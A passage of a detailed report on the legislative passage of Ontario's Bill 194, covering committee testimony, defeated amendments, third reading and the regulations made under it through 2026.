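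Thomas considered criminal justice the most important gap in Bill 194. He said that facial recognition, predictive policing and algorithms for bail and sentencing were the riskiest uses of AI because they affected people's liberty, and that the bill did not cover them. This was slightly overstated, because police service boards are institutions under MFIPPA and cabinet could have applied the AI rules to them by regulation. But nothing required cabinet to do so, and the government had named schools, hospitals and children's aid societies as its priorities. Thomas wanted a ban on real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as kidnapping and terrorism.

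Stéphane Sarrazin, a government member, asked whether it was better to pass something now and adapt it later. Thomas agreed in principle but said the bill "just isn't quite at the starting line yet." The bill's AI sections took up about a page and a half. Thomas said the EU's law ran to 140 pages and that he would not support a law that long in Ontario. Rakocevic had quoted 458 pages in the House, presumably from a differently printed version. Aris Babikian, another government member, still replied to Thomas that a 140-page bill was not practical. Lindsay said the LCO would support the bill if the committee accepted all its amendments.

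### The case for speed

Finlay, on the same panel as the LCO, urged the committee to pass the bill without delay. He said attackers were constantly hitting Ontario's public bodies, and organizations recovered far better if they had already written a plan and assigned roles. Regulations under the bill could require both. He thought the Charter of Rights and the Human Rights Code provided enough protection.

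Wong-Tam presented the two positions as opposites, but Finlay had come to talk about cyber security and the LCO about AI.

The technology companies broadly supported the bill. Robert Mackett of Proofpoint, a security firm, argued that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents would remove the stigma of admitting to one and help the government spot threats across the province. Denis Villeneuve of the IT services company Kyndryl recommended replacing outdated systems and checking the security of outside suppliers. Pamela Pelletier of Dell praised the bill's broad definition of AI, saying it would stay relevant as the technology changed.

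Some of the advice from industry suggested limited familiarity with the bill. Traoré asked Ontario to adopt the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, although the bill's definition already followed it closely. He also warned against punitive fines for organizations that suffered attacks, though Schedule 1 contained no penalties. His proposal of a 72-hour window for reporting breaches was more useful, since the bill left the timing of cyber incident reports to regulation.

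Others had an interest in the outcome. Roxana Sultan of the Vector Institute feared that the commissioner's new powers might discourage hospitals from sharing anonymized data for research. She suggested that Vector assess AI products for the public sector and that public money go only to products it had assessed. Skaidra Puodžiūnas of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, wanted public bodies to consider Ontario firms first when buying software and asked for a clause letting ministers give legal force to standards written by accredited bodies. She warned that strict limits on collecting data would favour large, established companies, a position that conflicted directly with Kosseim's sixth request.

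### Enforcement and small public bodies

Côté's testimony drew on a written submission that the Dais had made after McCarthy introduced the bill. He supported the bill and said he would do so even without a statement of principles, but he was more interested in whether anyone would have to obey it. He asked what would stop a ministry, a municipality or "a rogue university like mine" from ignoring the law, given the general clauses on non-compliance. He suggested stronger enforcement provisions and perhaps an independent regulator, either the privacy commissioner or another body with enough resources. As an example, he said police had broken privacy law by using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on images taken from the internet.

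Côté also wanted different rules for different sectors, introduced in stages, because a children's aid society could not do what a large hospital could. He supported incident reporting but worried that annual progress reports would turn into box-checking. Finlay thought those reports would keep organizations accountable. Côté's concern seems reasonable for the smallest bodies, whose staff would be writing the reports instead of fixing the problems.

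David Arbuckle, the executive director of AMCTO, made a similar case for municipalities, more than 60 per cent of which had fewer than 10,000 people. Some had as few as five staff. He asked for minimum standards that any municipality could meet, clearer rules on the appropriate use of AI, and money to carry them out. George Comrie, an engineer and the mayor of a small municipality, said many public agencies lacked the people and the funds to do what the bill asked. His organization, Engineers for the Profession, wanted the minister to be able to set qualifications for those who did the work.

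Arbuckle supported extending the new privacy duties to municipalities, but by completely overhauling MFIPPA rather than making a few amendments. The act still referred to CD-ROMs. He said McCarthy and his staff had been encouraging about its future.

### Children

Logan Shields, a home-schooled minor who spoke by telephone, pointed out that most school boards would not have to assess privacy risks or report breaches under Schedule 2, even though protecting children was the bill's stated priority. School boards fell under MFIPPA, which the bill left unchanged.

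Shields also opposed the Schedule 1 powers over minors' data and technology, which nearly everyone else had praised. He argued that a minister could use these powers to restrict children instead of protecting them, for example by issuing a directive that stopped students from using school computers to contact the Ombudsman or the privacy commissioner. The government had already restricted phones in schools without making an exception for such calls. Shields wanted the same privacy protection for people of every age.

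To show what can happen when schools are unprepared, Jasminder Sekhon of Victim Services Toronto described a student who had used an app to make realistic nude images of 11-year-old girls from their social media photographs and had shown them to others. The images had since disappeared, and the police did not have enough evidence to lay charges. Sekhon asked that the bill require schools to have a set response to such cases, counselling for victims, a way to report abuse, and lessons on consent and digital technology. The powers in Schedule 1 covered data and school technology and would have addressed little of this.

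## Committee amendments, third reading and royal assent

The justice committee considered Bill 194 clause by clause on 21 November, two days after the deadline for filing amendments. Of the 32 amendments before the committee, the government moved two, and both passed. The other 30 came from the NDP, and the Liberals and Greens put forward none. The committee defeated 27 of the NDP amendments, Chris Glover withdrew one, and the chair, Lorne Coe, ruled two out of order.

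Under the time allocation order, Coe would have put any amendments still outstanding at 7 p.m. to a vote without debate. The committee sat from 9 to 10:15 a.m., resumed at 1:20 p.m. and finished the bill at about 2:40 p.m., according to the official transcript, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024). More than four hours remained for debate, yet government members gave no reason for opposing any of the last ten amendments they defeated. Brian Riddell, who spoke for the government on most of the other amendments, said only that he was ready to vote on each of the ten.

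| No. | Subject | Mover | Outcome (for–against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the privacy commissioner's existing powers over bodies under EDSTA | NDP | Lost, no recorded vote |
| 2 | Update the minister's title | Government | Carried, 6–1 |
| 3 | Exclude the Legislative Assembly from EDSTA | Government | Carried, 6–1 |
| 4 | Set principles for AI and require consultation on regulations | NDP | Lost, 1–6 |
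| 5 | Send the commissioner reports of cyber incidents involving personal information | NDP | Lost, 1–6 |
| 9, 15 | Publish the minister's directives | NDP | Lost, 1–6 each |
| 12 | Ban certain uses of AI | NDP | Lost, 1–6 |
| 16 | Protect whistle-blowers under EDSTA | NDP | Lost, 1–6 |
| 17 | Treat children's personal information as sensitive | NDP | Lost, 1–6 |
| 23 | Let anyone with reasonable grounds complain to the commissioner | NDP | Lost, 1–6 |
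| 30 | Ban reprisals against whistle-blowers under FIPPA | NDP | Lost, 2–6 |
| 32 | Add human rights to the preamble | NDP | Out of order |

### The two changes that passed

The first government amendment added "and Procurement" to the minister's title because the ministry had changed its name since May. Glover voted against it without giving a reason.

The second amendment added the words "other than the Assembly" to the definition of a public sector entity, which had included the legislature as an institution under FIPPA. Brian Saunderson, a government member, said the exclusion preserved the separation between the legislature and the executive. Glover thought the assembly should follow the same rules as everyone else, and complained that members already had looser conflict-of-interest rules than school trustees. Saunderson's reason was sound, since the original wording would have let a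 minister issue binding directives to the body that holds ministers to account, but the amendment removed the bill's rules for the assembly without replacing them.

The rest of the text stayed as McCarthy introduced it. After the bill passed, the law firm WeirFoulds compared the two versions and called the exclusion of the assembly the only significant amendment.

### The commissioner's role

Glover's first amendment would have confirmed that Patricia Kosseim's powers under existing privacy laws still applied to bodies covered by EDSTA. It would have given her no new powers, so it fell well short of the independent oversight of AI she had requested. Will Bouma nonetheless suggested that she resign, win a seat and become the minister if she wanted to oversee the law. Kristyn Wong-Tam called this absurd, and Coe warned members against such language.

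Bouma also argued that officers of the legislature should investigate and report, as the Integrity Commissioner does, and leave powers to elected members. But Kosseim could already issue binding orders, and Schedule 2 of the government's own bill extended that power. Riddell said that Schedule 1 already set out Kosseim's oversight role, but the schedule does not mention her.

Two amendments would have required the minister to consult Kosseim before issuing directives on cyber security or on technology for children. Riddell said the government already consulted her regularly and that a legal duty could slow its response to an attack. The risk of delay is a fair objection to the cyber security amendment but a weaker one to the children's technology amendment, since rules for classroom software are seldom urgent.

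He opposed sending her reports of cyber incidents because Schedule 2 already required institutions to report privacy breaches to her. But Schedule 2 did not apply to municipalities or most school boards, so the amendment would have filled a gap. Another amendment called for an annual report from the minister on the number, types and outcomes of incidents. Riddell objected to reporting to the commissioner, which the amendment did not call for. The committee also defeated a proposal for Kosseim to review FIPPA every year, which Riddell said was outside the bill's scope.

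### Principles and prohibited uses

The NDP's broadest amendment would have required the minister to develop a governance framework with ten elements. The framework would have drawn on Kosseim's principles for AI, required public bodies to assess risks before using a system, and provided for independent reviews of compliance. It would also have covered buying from Ontario creators, storing data in Ontario and protecting election data.

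A second part of the same amendment would have required the minister to publish the text of each proposed regulation, consider public comments and report to cabinet on any changes. Whoever made the regulation would also have had to consult Kosseim. These requirements would have put much of McCarthy's promise to post draft regulations into law.

Riddell said the amendment duplicated existing frameworks and reduced flexibility. It was easy to vote down because members who wanted the principles also had to accept the purchasing rules.

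Glover argued that the principles belonged in the statute because the government had used the "notwithstanding" clause in three bills. The clause allows a legislature to override certain rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Saunderson replied that the amendment would not remove that power, and Coe, who had already ruled the argument off topic, ended the debate. Saunderson was right that a later statute could override any principles written into this one, but until one did, the principles would have limited what the minister and public bodies could do under EDSTA.

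The proposed bans covered the four uses Kosseim had listed, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases, and several others. Riddell called the list over-restrictive and said existing guidelines addressed many of the concerns. His objection to the first item, "automated decision making", was reasonable, because it was unqualified and could have stopped a public body from using AI even for routine decisions. Kosseim's examples were much narrower. Riddell did not explain what beneficial use the other bans would have prevented.

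Glover told government members that opposing the bans meant voting for facial scraping and behavioural manipulation. That does not follow, because cabinet could still prohibit those uses by regulation. Coe cut him off when he began describing a Tom Cruise film about predicting crimes, and the committee recessed before voting. After lunch it defeated the amendment and approved section 5, the main section on AI. Coe then let Glover give the speech on section 5 that he had missed his chance to give. Riddell answered that the government had thought about the bill in depth and that "the majority rules."

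Both sides misdescribed another amendment to section 5. Glover said it would only require that people know when they were dealing with an AI system, and Riddell warned that it could reveal weaknesses to hackers. The section already required the public bodies it covered to provide information about their use of AI. The amendment added only the results of any compliance assessment to that information. Riddell's warning might have been accurate if he had limited it to those results.

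The committee also rejected a requirement that accountability frameworks include a process for handling complaints, which Riddell preferred to leave to regulation. Another amendment would have added supply-chain risks, attack detection and other items to the list of what a cyber security program could include. Riddell feared the cost to small organizations, but the list only described what a regulation might require, so the additions would have cost them nothing until cabinet made such a regulation.

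### Unpublished directives

When Glover moved an amendment to make the minister publish cyber security directives, Riddell answered that some could expose operational details. Riddell added that nothing prevented the government from publishing the safe ones. Glover then asked whether he could change his amendment on the spot. The clerk told him the time allocation order did not allow it.

He did not say what the change would be. An exception for sensitive details would have met Riddell's objection and still required the minister to publish the rest, but under the order the committee could only accept or reject the original wording. Glover called this "extremely undemocratic." The committee later rejected the same requirement for directives on children's technology, after Riddell said that publication could put children's data at risk.

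### Children, complaints and whistle-blowers

Glover also wanted FIPPA to treat children's personal information as sensitive, which was one of Kosseim's six requests. Riddell replied that labelling only one kind of information could make the law harder to interpret, and that Schedule 1 was the better place to address this because FIPPA did not cover school boards or children's aid societies. Glover asked whether he was proposing to amend Schedule 1, and Riddell said he was ready to vote. The committee had already approved Schedule 1, after defeating an amendment that would have extended the minister's directives on children's technology to bodies such as hospitals. Riddell had opposed that amendment because hospitals serve people of all ages.

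The amendment on complaints addressed one of the two priorities Kosseim had named when Riddell asked her. It would have let anyone with reasonable grounds complain about a breach of FIPPA's privacy rules, even if no institution had notified them. The amendment failed, though the government offered no argument against it. A related amendment to let the commissioner review any person's compliance, rather than only an institution's, also failed.

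The NDP proposed a new whistle-blower clause in EDSTA that would provide for confidentiality, a ban on reprisals and fines of up to $5,000. Riddell said the Public Service of Ontario Act already protected people who reported wrongdoing. That act deals with the provincial public service, but many of the people who would work under EDSTA were employees of school boards, hospitals and municipalities. The committee then defeated a ban on reprisals in FIPPA and an amendment extending the existing whistle-blower clause to wrongdoing by any person. Coe ruled the accompanying offence out of order because it depended on the defeated ban.

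The remaining amendments to Schedule 2 were narrower, and all failed:

- Two would have made institutions take the sensitivity of information into account. Riddell said of the first that the bill already implied this, but also that it would force institutions to develop new criteria.
- Two concerned privacy impact assessments. Institutions could have delayed safeguards until after collection only if the risks were minimal, and would have had to update an assessment before any significant change to its contents, including a change of safeguards.
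- One would have limited how outside recipients used personal information and made them report losses to the institution that had supplied it.
- Two dealt with the records the commissioner could examine in a review and the confidentiality of information.

### Human rights and the preamble

Early in the day, Bouma and Saunderson had told the New Democrats to save their arguments about human rights for an amendment to the preamble. When Glover moved that amendment in the afternoon, Coe ruled it out of order, and members never debated it. A committee could make a substantive change to a preamble only if other amendments made one necessary, he said, and none had.

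The loss of the NDP's proposed preamble was mostly symbolic, since the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario had warned in her submission that a preamble does not have the force of law. She had recommended a purpose clause instead. The NDP's version would also have replaced the existing preamble, including its reference to "independent oversight".

Before the final vote, Glover and Saunderson disagreed about what Charles Finlay of the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst had told the committee. Glover counted him among the witnesses who wanted principles in the statute, while Saunderson said he had opposed writing human rights into it. Each was partly right, since Finlay had tentatively accepted the principles but thought existing human rights law was sufficient. Saunderson also said that section 14 specifically required compliance with the Human Rights Code, but the section does not name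 the Code. It provides that other statutes prevail over EDSTA in a conflict.

The committee approved the amended bill by a show of hands.

### Third reading on 25 November

Coe presented the committee's report to the House early in the afternoon of 25 November, and members adopted it without debate. Third reading began shortly after 3 p.m. The time allocation order allowed 55 minutes: 25 for the government, 25 for the official opposition and five for the independents. Only McCarthy, Glover and the Liberal Ted Hsu spoke, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *L185* (2024), the day's Hansard.

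McCarthy called the bill one of the most transformative in the province's history and urged the House to support it unanimously. He listed recent cyber attacks, including one that cost the Huron-Superior Catholic District School Board almost $1 million. He said Ontario would be among the first places in Canada to regulate cyber security, children's data and AI in the public sector at the same time. He quoted Kosseim's remark that the bill "charts a path" towards public confidence in how institutions protect personal information, and promised to work with her on further improvements. Four days earlier, government members had defeated several improvements she had requested.

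Glover began by saying, "We need this bill." His four goals for it were responsible use of AI, protection from cyber attacks, support for Ontario's technology companies and protection of jobs. He said the bill did a couple of these things, but none well. He wanted a plan to move workers into other jobs if AI replaced them, as well as money and security tools for small public bodies. One mayor had told him that a municipality with five employees relied on one of them to handle technology alongside other work.

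He also warned against storing Ontarians' data in the United States, where the government could obtain it under the PATRIOT Act. Most of his speech was about the lack of guidelines in the statute. He described automated systems that had wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan and cut home care for disabled people in Arkansas. He acknowledged that many of these were ordinary algorithms rather than AI. That makes them weaker evidence about the bill, because the bill's definition of AI might not cover such systems unless cabinet added them.

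Glover told the House that the committee had voted down all 32 of the NDP's amendments, but it had actually voted down 27 of 30. He regretted those defeats but did not say how his party would vote.

Hsu, the member for Kingston and the Islands, welcomed the legislation but found it "very strange" that the government had limited debate on a subject that would affect society for a long time. Members could not question the speakers. He said a centre for people with developmental disabilities in his riding already employed one person full time on cyber security. He also said the government had cut funding for the Vector Institute in 2019. He suggested regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. He asked the government to follow through after the bill passed. No Green member spoke.

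The presiding member then put the question and declared the motion carried. The House held no recorded division, so Hansard does not show how any member or party voted on the final bill. The bill received royal assent within about half an hour.

### The commissioner's verdict

In a blog post soon afterwards, Kosseim called Bill 194 "arguably the most consequential bill of the current legislative session" (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*, Law360 Canada). She thought the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians.

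She said the bill left all the critical rules to a government that would oversee its own institutions. She argued that the statute should have included her principles for AI and ways for people to challenge decisions, and she repeated her objection to the narrow right of complaint. She slightly overstated her case when she said the bill mentioned none of her principles, since section 5 provides for accountability frameworks, though only once cabinet makes a regulation.

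### What came into force

Very little took effect on royal assent. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's text of the act brought its short opening sections into force that day, along with the change to ServiceOntario's use of customer information. The rest needed proclamation, which came in two stages under an order that cabinet made on 28 January 2025:

| Date in force | Provisions |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | The substantive sections of EDSTA, and some changes to FIPPA, including the whistle-blower clause |
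| 1 July 2025 | Most of the new privacy duties, including impact assessments and breach notices, and the commissioner's power to review information practices |

The government could make regulations once EDSTA was in force, but took more than a year to produce any. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), on cyber security, and *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), on students' data, both date from 12 March 2026 and took effect on 1 July.

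The cyber security regulation covers many hospitals, colleges and universities, school boards and children's aid societies. They must name a contact person, assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents to the ministry within 72 hours of confirming them. IBM's witness had suggested the 72-hour period to the committee. The Government of Ontario's list of covered bodies does not include municipalities.

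The second regulation applies only to school boards, which must give notice when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software provider. The notice goes to a parent or guardian if the student is under 16, and otherwise to the student. This requirement is much weaker than the ban on selling student data that McCarthy suggested in May 2024.

Neither regulation deals with AI, as the law firm Hicks Morley notes in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026). In April 2026, Christopher Parsons, director of research and technology in Kosseim's office, called the AI law "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*, 2026).

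Other rules and guidance partly fill the gap. A provincial directive on responsible AI applies to ministries and provincial agencies, but not to hospitals or school boards. According to Lerners LLP's *AI Governance Reimagined*, the privacy commissioner's office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued principles for public bodies in January 2026. Neither organization can make regulations under EDSTA.

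Ontario's official e-Laws text shows no amendments to EDSTA, so the act's AI duties still depend on regulations. In September 2026, an entry on the act in an OECD policy database still described its benefits as expected "if regulations are approved". Cabinet had apparently made no AI regulation by early December, two years after royal assent.
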